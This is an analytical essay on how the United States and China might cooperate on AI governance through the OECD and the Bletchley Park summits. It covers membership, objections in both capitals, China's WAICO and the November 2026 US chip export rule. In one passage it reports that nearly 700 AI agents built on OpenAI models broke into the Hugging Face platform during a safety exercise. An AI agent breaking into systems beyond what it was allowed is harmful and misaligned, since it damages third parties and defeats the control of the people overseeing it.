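# How the United States and China could cooperate on AI governance through the OECD and the Bletchley Park process

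## The two forums and where each country stands

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an organisation of 38 countries that compares national policies and writes common standards. In 2019 its members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence (AI). The Bletchley Park process is newer and less formal. It consists of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the scientific report, government institutes and company commitments that grew out of them. The United States belongs to the OECD and helped to launch the first summit. China is not a member of the OECD, but it can attend some meetings by invitation, and it signed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

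American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Neither the OECD nor the summits can impose rules on those companies or their governments. Both forums work through voluntary commitments, so their value to the two countries depends on what each government agrees to and whether it keeps those commitments.

### The OECD and its Recommendation on AI

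The OECD has existed since 1961, and its members include the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most countries of the European Union. Each member sends an ambassador to the Council, which defines and oversees the OECD's work, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. The European Union also takes part. China joins in the OECD's daily work without being a member, as one of five large economies that the OECD calls Key Partners. The others are Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa.

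The OECD Council can adopt several kinds of legal instrument, and not all of them bind governments. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, while a Recommendation is not legally binding. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD describes Recommendations as "a political commitment to the principles they contain" and says it expects governments to do their best to carry them out. No court can enforce a Recommendation and the OECD has no penalty for ignoring one, so a government that falls short mainly risks being compared unfavourably with its peers.

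The OECD produced its AI Recommendation in about a year. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, and more than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities joined it. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft that March, and ministers meeting as the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. China had no vote on the text because it was not a member.

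The OECD AI Principles form the core of the Recommendation. Five of them concern values:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Five further recommendations to governments cover investment in research, the digital infrastructure and data that AI needs, regulation, workers' skills, and international co-operation. The wording throughout is general. Under the safety principle, for example, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks", and the Council left each government to decide what is unreasonable.

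The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. According to the OECD, the United States, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations all use this definition in laws, frameworks or guidance. In May 2024 the Council added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This revision brought the Recommendation closer to the concerns about advanced AI that had led to the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier.

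A government that has formally accepted the Recommendation is an Adherent. All 38 members are Adherents, and the Council invites non-members to adhere as well. The OECD's five-year report on the text (2024) lists eight non-members that had done so as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, when the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of non-member Adherents at ten. That would make 48 with the members, whereas the OECD's own overview of July 2026 has 47. China is very unlikely to be an Adherent, since its adherence would have been major news.

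China has nonetheless endorsed much of the same material indirectly. In June 2019, at the Osaka summit of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. This is a weaker step than adhering to the OECD principles, because it does not commit a government to take part in the OECD's later reporting on how governments apply them.

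The Digital Policy Committee does the OECD's continuing work on AI. It grew out of a committee on information, computer and communications policy that the Council created in 1982, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). In 2022 the committee set up a Working Party on AI Governance, which directs the OECD's work on AI policy. Most of the working party's delegates are officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The European Commission also takes part, as do bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community.

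The Working Party's delegates study how countries design and evaluate their AI policies, write practical guidance on the principles, oversee the collection of data on AI and try to anticipate new developments. The OECD also asks the Working Party to reach out to non-member countries and help them apply OECD standards, so contact with Chinese officials would fall within its ordinary duties. It can draw on a public database of national policies and an informal network of outside experts. According to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments in more than 70 jurisdictions had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives to the database by May 2023. The number of jurisdictions is well above the number of Adherents, which suggests that a country can share information there before it accepts any text.

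The OECD supervises the Recommendation only lightly. The committee must report on it to the Council within five years of its latest revision, by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The 2024 report concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained fully relevant, but this was the OECD's assessment of its own standard.

China may attend individual meetings of the committee and its working parties as an Invitee, the lowest of three ranks for non-members. The Council offered China the next rank in 2006, but China had not accepted by May 2023, when the committee last updated the OECD's *Participation Plan*.

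The OECD houses a second body with its own membership, the Global Partnership on AI. Fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched it in 2020 as a separate initiative to promote responsible AI, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries and the European Union. The members include non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil, Singapore and Senegal, but not China. A new country must first adhere to the Recommendation, and the existing members must then admit it by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States, could keep China out.

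### The Bletchley Park process

The British government brought together ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, from misuse by criminals and terrorists to loss of human control. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The summits are not based on a treaty. Each host sets the agenda and decides whom to invite, so the emphasis has changed from one summit to the next. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

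The process has produced four kinds of result:

- Governments sign summit declarations, beginning with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, called for international co-operation on the risks of AI.
- An international group of scientists under the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, which sums up the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause.
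- Ten governments and government bodies have formed a network of AI safety institutes, the general name for government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.
- Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to publish how they measure severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and not to deploy models that exceed them.

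China signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from the American research institution Brookings, called the reason "not entirely clear" and suggested that Beijing might see the text as too Western in outlook. The Chinese developer Zhipu did sign the company commitments at Seoul. Brookings took this as a trial balloon by the Chinese authorities, which is plausible but a guess about their motives. The 30 countries invited to Bletchley Park, along with the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union, nominate the advisory panel for the scientific report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. China can therefore name a panel member whether or not it signs a given declaration.

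The network of institutes is the most exclusive of the four. It began in November 2024, when the American institute convened the first members in San Francisco. It has since dropped "safety" from its title and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members have also changed names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The institutes measure and advise, and Brookings noted in 2024 that they were not regulators.

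In an analysis published shortly before the American election of November 2024, Brookings called the process "somewhat fragile" and was unsure how a second Trump administration would regard it. The administration has kept the United States in the network, but with its own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States seeks practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials could reasonably read the last of these aims as directed at them.

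### How the two forums differ from the United Nations and from bilateral talks

Nearly all states belong to the United Nations, and both the United States and China hold permanent seats and vetoes in its Security Council. It is the obvious place for a claim to speak for the world, and countries that build no frontier AI have a voice there. However, a text that almost every state can accept tends to include little detail about how to test a model or when to withdraw one. The OECD can go into more detail because it works with fewer governments and with officials who specialize in AI policy, but the United States is a member and China is not. Both countries have attended the Bletchley Park summits from the beginning, as have the companies that build the models, but the summit texts depend on who hosts and who chooses to sign.

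Bilateral talks also let two governments discuss military uses or a particular company's model in confidence, without having to satisfy anyone else. Official dialogue between governments is known as Track 1. Unofficial dialogue between experts who do not speak for their governments, known as Track 2, can continue when official contacts have stopped. Vocabulary is a minor complication because the US administration has, since September 2026, used "super intelligence" (SI) for what China and most others call AI.

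But a dispute over trade or Taiwan can easily disrupt a bilateral channel, since either side can cancel the next meeting and there may be no secretariat to keep the work going. The OECD's committees and the scientific report continue during such disputes. Britain, Japan, Singapore and others can also contribute, since they have their own testing institutes. And a government may find it easier to accept a text from a group of countries than one its rival proposed.

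The forums still can't replace one another. If an American or Chinese model caused an AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm), the two governments could probably warn each other fastest through direct contact. But they would still need a common definition of an incident and some agreement about which ones are serious, which a standing committee or a network of technical institutes is better equipped to work out.

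### Present status

The entries on membership of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network come from the organisations' own 2026 lists; the network's most recent list is in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two of the entries for China rest on older documents. Its rank in the Digital Policy Committee comes from the plan of May 2023, and its absence from the Adherents comes from the list of December 2023. Anyone relying on either in a negotiation should first confirm it with the OECD. Each country has stayed out of one summit declaration that the other's partners signed, China in Seoul in 2024 and the United States in Paris in 2025.

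| Body or text | United States | China | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member | Not a member; Key Partner, and Invitee in the Digital Policy Committee | OECD, 2026, for members; OECD, May 2023, for China's rank |
| OECD AI Recommendation | Adherent | Not an Adherent | OECD, list as of December 2023 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Member since its founding in 2020 | Not a member | OECD, July 2026 |
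| AI summits | Signed the Bletchley Declaration; did not sign in Paris | Signed the Bletchley Declaration; did not sign in Seoul | Brookings, 2024, for China at Bletchley Park and Seoul |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member; convened the network in 2024 | Not a member | AISI, July 2026; NIST, February 2026 |

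## Objections in Beijing

Chinese leaders and diplomats have said a lot in public about global AI governance but much less about the OECD. Most of their statements promote the United Nations, the interests of developing countries and, since July 2025, a new Chinese-led organisation. Outsiders therefore have to infer some of China's reasons for keeping its distance from the OECD's AI work and not signing the Seoul Declaration.

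Most official Chinese statements start from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and it supported discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern the technology. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit whose host and guests it had not chosen, so its stated principles evidently leave some room for exceptions.

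### Rules written without China

The charge that the OECD is a rich countries' club has much truth in it. Most of its 38 members are rich, though a few, such as Mexico, Colombia and Türkiye, are middle-income. These members wrote the AI Recommendation, and only they can vote to change it. Chinese officials describe their own approach as the opposite. In June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, presented China's planned AI organisation as a response to developing countries' call to close the digital divide. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the office promised governance through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

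The UN has also made this complaint. According to a UN announcement carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying of AI in Shanghai in July 2026, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

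China is an awkward spokesman for excluded countries, however, because it is one of the few countries with substantial AI computing power. A UN scientific panel reported in 2026 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

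The OECD's strongest reply is that non-members, including several developing countries, have adhered to the Recommendation, and that China welcomed the G20 version of the principles. This only partly answers the objection, because a non-member that adheres accepts a text that others wrote, including its wording on human rights and democratic values. The G20 gave China a chance to endorse the principles, but not to draft them from the beginning.

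China's record elsewhere in the OECD is better evidence that its lack of membership is not the real obstacle. In 2015 it joined the OECD Development Centre, which works on policy for developing and emerging economies. It also took part on an equal footing in the OECD-hosted negotiations on taxing multinational companies, and in October 2021 it joined more than 130 other jurisdictions in backing a minimum tax of 15% on the largest firms. Governments were still writing the rules when China took part in those talks, and it had a lot to lose by staying away because the outcome would affect its companies and tax revenue. The AI Recommendation is not binding, so China has much less reason to join it.

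The objection that the rules were written without China is weaker against the Bletchley Park process, because China attended the 2023 summit and accepted the Bletchley Declaration. It could fairly complain, though, that it has no guaranteed place at later summits or in the network of AI safety institutes.

### The preference for the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote, and developing countries form a large majority. China has used this well. In July 2024, with American support, the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A few months earlier China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Each country has thus supported a text on AI that the other drafted, which has not happened at the OECD or the summits.

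The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the largest test of the UN route so far. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. The UN invited all 193 member states to take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society, and El Salvador and Estonia supplied the co-chairs. The plenary sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

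The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This gives some support to the Chinese argument that a forum centred on frontier risks does not reflect what most governments want, although those governments may still consider safety important.

The Dialogue decided very little. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported calls for an inclusive governance system and a shift from abstract ethics to practical measures, but no specific commitment by any government. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. The scientific panel presented its report, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies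 because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues reported that experts at a Brookings discussion two weeks after the Dialogue pointed out that its present mandate covers only that one further meeting.

The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. She did not reject the process, but Washington would probably have sent a minister if it had expected the Dialogue to produce rules.

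Chinese experts were more visible than Chinese officials. The Xinhua reporters 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, quoted two Chinese experts and no Chinese official. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that developing countries lacked the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their security and set standards, and he presented China's work through the UN as a remedy. He also recommended open-source AI, which countries can adapt to their own needs. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University defended open scientific cooperation at a side event that his institute ran with a Swiss institute. Chinese officials were more prominent at the end of July, when China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations on Xi's proposals, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН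 по Световната конференция за ИИ*.

The best argument against relying on the UN came from Annalena Baerbock, then president of its General Assembly, who told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The OECD's committees and the institutes' network could do the detailed technical work and then offer the results to the UN.

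China's conduct also suggests that it prefers to work through the UN but does not insist on it. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was agreed outside the UN. Fu's briefing presented support for the UN process and for China's own AI organisation as one policy, although that organisation is not a UN body either. An American or European negotiator could reasonably ask why the UN's central role should rule out the OECD but not an organisation in Shanghai.

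### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It therefore has its own treaty and no formal place in the UN system.

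Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization on the first day. They included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, the same number of members as the OECD.

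China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published in Beijing Daily (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China was the first country to ratify and would push ahead with putting the organisation into operation. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month.

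The date the agreement takes effect is less certain. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the site may have confused the two. China's foreign ministry could settle the question, because China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

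WAICO's planned work overlaps with that of the OECD and the AI safety institutes. The Russian government listed its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and encouraging open-source development, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Russia's digital ministry added joint research, pilot projects and common approaches to assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI systems. But the ministry also said that this was a framework agreement for voluntary cooperation, according to Kommersant's *Нейросетям подписали глобальное развитие*. The agreement does not oblige members to use particular models or regulate the transfer of technology between them. The draft limits the organisation to civilian purposes, according to Kazakhstan's summary in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации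 сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

In 2026 WAICO's work consisted mostly of collecting signatures and ratifications. Its members also held their first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official used the meeting to condemn American and Israeli use of AI in war. The civilian mandate evidently does not keep military disputes out of WAICO's meetings, which would make it harder for any American government to attend.

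Experts at the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and they noted the absence of Western countries. They also said that few African countries took part, though ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Their doubts about its commitments are better founded, since the agreement requires so little of its members. But the OECD's Recommendation isn't binding either, and it still influenced how several countries' laws define AI. WAICO could gain influence in the same way if its members adopt common standards or buy systems that meet them.

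China's lack of interest in the OECD, where it would be a guest, is probably due in part to its wish to lead a body of its own. But countries don't have to choose between the two. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, and it is also an Adherent to the OECD Recommendation and a member of the Global Partnership on AI. Indonesia and South Africa, which are OECD Key Partners like Brazil and China, also signed the WAICO agreement.

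Beijing says that it wants WAICO to be open too. In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. The European Commission had received a similar invitation in October, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relied on a Brussels news service and its unnamed sources. China risked little by making these invitations, and both would put the invitee in the position that China dislikes at the OECD. The United States would be joining a treaty that it did not help to write, with a headquarters in Shanghai.

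### The fear that safety is a pretext

Chinese officials often describe security arguments as a cover for holding other countries back. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, described this as an obvious rebuke to American policy. The suspicion has some basis. A country that already leads in AI would find it easier to accept a limit on the most capable models, and the United States has made countering authoritarian influence one of its aims in the institutes' network. An official in Beijing could conclude that any shared finding about a dangerous Chinese model would soon be used to argue for restricting Chinese companies.

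The strongest reply is that safety commitments most restrict whoever is ahead. The first models to exceed the risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul to set will probably come from the leading American developers. Until Chinese companies catch up, China benefits from those limits without having to restrict its own models. Zhipu, a Chinese company, has accepted the same commitments.

Chinese authorities also appear to take many of the risks seriously for their own reasons. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the categories of the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work to track those risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating AI models. WAICO's founders listed safe and trustworthy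 AI among its aims. The Brookings participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought they would do so only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Others thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

The objection is therefore mainly about who decides that a model is unsafe and what follows from that decision. It would apply in any forum where a safety finding could become a reason for trade restrictions, though least in the UN panel, whose co-chairs avoid making recommendations. At the OECD and in the Bletchley Park process, the two countries could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what each may do with shared results. Such an agreement could fail without either country renouncing it, and an American restriction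 justified by a joint evaluation would be a sign that it had.

### Doubts about American good faith

American controls on the export of advanced chips make this suspicion worse. Xi openly criticised them in Shanghai and said that AI should not be one country's solo effort, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The United States has also gathered partners in Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the European Union. To Beijing, a request for cooperation on safety can look like a request for information from a government that is trying to slow China down.

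The United States helped launch the Bletchley Park process but later refused to sign the Paris declaration, so Chinese officials can also reasonably wonder whether a commitment they make to one American administration will matter to the next.

But chip controls have not stopped China from cooperating before. The United States tightened them in October 2023, about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The two governments also announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, during what The Business Times called an escalating technology war. Distrust seems to affect how much China will share more than whether it will attend. It probably matters little for a general declaration but a great deal for joint testing, where each side would have to reveal something about its models or methods.

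This objection concerns the United States, not the OECD or the summits, so changing the forum would not remove it. It would still apply if the United States accepted Xie's invitation to join WAICO. Some experts at the Brookings discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would deepen the division into two camps, which seems likely if governments come to treat membership of one as a reason to refuse to join the other.

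### Which objections a forum can answer

China has no vote at the OECD and no place in the institutes' network. These are faults in the forums, and their members could at least partly correct them. The other objections would arise almost anywhere, although choosing tasks carefully can make them matter less. A negotiator can test whether an objection is sincere by offering to remove its cause. For example, if Chinese officials turned down an equal part in drafting a new OECD text, the complaint about rules written without China would look much weaker.

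| Objection | Where it applies | Sign that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written without China | The OECD above all; the institutes' network; the summits much less | Chinese officials comment on drafts before the OECD adopts them |
| Preference for the United Nations | Any forum outside the UN, with exceptions for Bletchley Park and WAICO | Chinese diplomats use OECD or summit work in UN sessions |
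| Wish to lead | Any body that other countries run | WAICO and the OECD share definitions or publish joint work |
| Safety as a pretext | Anywhere that a safety finding could justify trade restrictions | Chinese institutes publish test results in a format that others also use |
| Doubt about American good faith | Anywhere that the United States takes part | Meetings go ahead as planned after new chip controls |

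## Objections in Washington and allied capitals

The United States helped create both forums, but since January 2025 its government has objected to international governance of AI, whoever takes part. Many American officials and members of Congress also object to working with China in particular, because they believe closer contact would help Chinese companies and the Chinese military catch up. Allied governments have been more willing to work through international bodies, though they share some of the wariness about China.

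### The rejection of global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President J.D. Vance went to the Paris summit in February 2025 to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. At the UN Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee the same year, the U.S. government called attempts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive", but said it was ready to work with other countries to foster innovation.

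Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, which in practice meant that countries would run their own AI systems on American technology.

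Yet the United States signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, along with about 90 countries and international organisations, including China. Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" in his speech, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. He evidently objects to international bodies having authority over American AI. The OECD Recommendation and the summit declarations do not raise that problem, because they leave each government to write its own rules.

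The policy has commercial motives as well as constitutional ones. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. It has also doubted that AI is dangerous enough to justify international rules, and Kratsios told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". The wish to spread American standards could work in the OECD's favour, because the definitions and testing practices it adopts tend to reach many other countries.

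In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Werbach (2025) attributed the change to a different view of the race with China. The Biden administration thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily win it, so it made sense to manage common dangers along the way. The Trump administration thinks one country will win. It therefore dropped much of the earlier work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and narrowed the work of the AI safety institutes and NIST to cybersecurity and alignment (whether a system does what its makers intend). These two subjects also matter most for frontier AI, so more of the Bletchley Park agenda survived than one would expect from the speeches.

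There is less evidence about the OECD itself. The administration has left several multilateral organisations, but not the OECD's AI bodies or the network of institutes. Trump did attack one piece of OECD work on his first day back in office, declaring that the agreement on taxing multinational companies had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He has less to object to in the AI Recommendation, which is not binding. However, the United States could remain a member while contributing less, since its delegates could stop proposing projects or sending specialists to the Working Party on AI Governance without anyone announcing a change of policy.

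### The talks with China in autumn 2026

The administration, which once called existential risk a fixation, has changed its position on risk more than its position on institutions. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

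But no international body or third country has a role in these arrangements. The leaders did not put the military agreement in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". American officials can therefore talk to China about AI while rejecting a role for the UN without contradicting themselves. Anyone hoping to bring the United States further into OECD or summit work can take the talks as a sign of interest in the subject, but should expect the resistance to institutions to continue.

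### The fear of losing the lead

Bessent told CNBC after the November meeting that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which made any cooperation harder. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

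American officials also see Chinese AI itself as a danger. Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from foreign models, which he described as predominantly Chinese, and that strong American laboratories were the best defence. This was an exaggeration, because in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The incident weakens the case that AI security is a purely Chinese problem, and it gives Beijing a reason of its own to ask for information.

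Theft is a more specific worry. The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with them and enough chips can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some weights, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Protection now depends mainly on the companies' own security and on laws against theft. An American company would have good reason to refuse any joint test that required it to hand over weights.

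Sanctions are another obstacle, because some of the Chinese organisations best placed to take part are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send listed organisations controlled goods, software or technology. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has hosted international meetings on AI safety.

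The listing does not prevent a Zhipu employee from attending a summit or reading a published OECD paper, since export controls do not cover published information. But it matters when an American laboratory wants to share unpublished technical details. Few company lawyers would approve that without written assurance from the government, so the list probably discourages more contact than it forbids.

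### The export rule of 16 November 2026

The dispute over chips shows how quickly these concerns can affect diplomacy. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

Chinese companies got around US chip export controls by renting computing power abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This seemed lawful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, because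 the provider ships nothing to the customer.

BIS (2026) released a rule to close this route in mid-November, effective 19 November. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American regulators use for chips. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cited TechCrunch. Developers of frontier models use tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit leaves Chinese companies enough for modest commercial work but far too little to train a leading model.

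Several further terms, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out, make the rule hard to avoid:

- Networked data centres that operate as a single system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.
- Data centres that already exceed the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.
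- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale.

BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the details.

The Chinese government objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and asked the United States to return to settling differences through consultation, in a statement carried in the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

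Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the day the rule took effect. China's account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This is good evidence that Beijing can object strongly to a chip control without breaking off talks on AI, at least when both leaders want the meeting to go well. But China may have been holding back countermeasures, and the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

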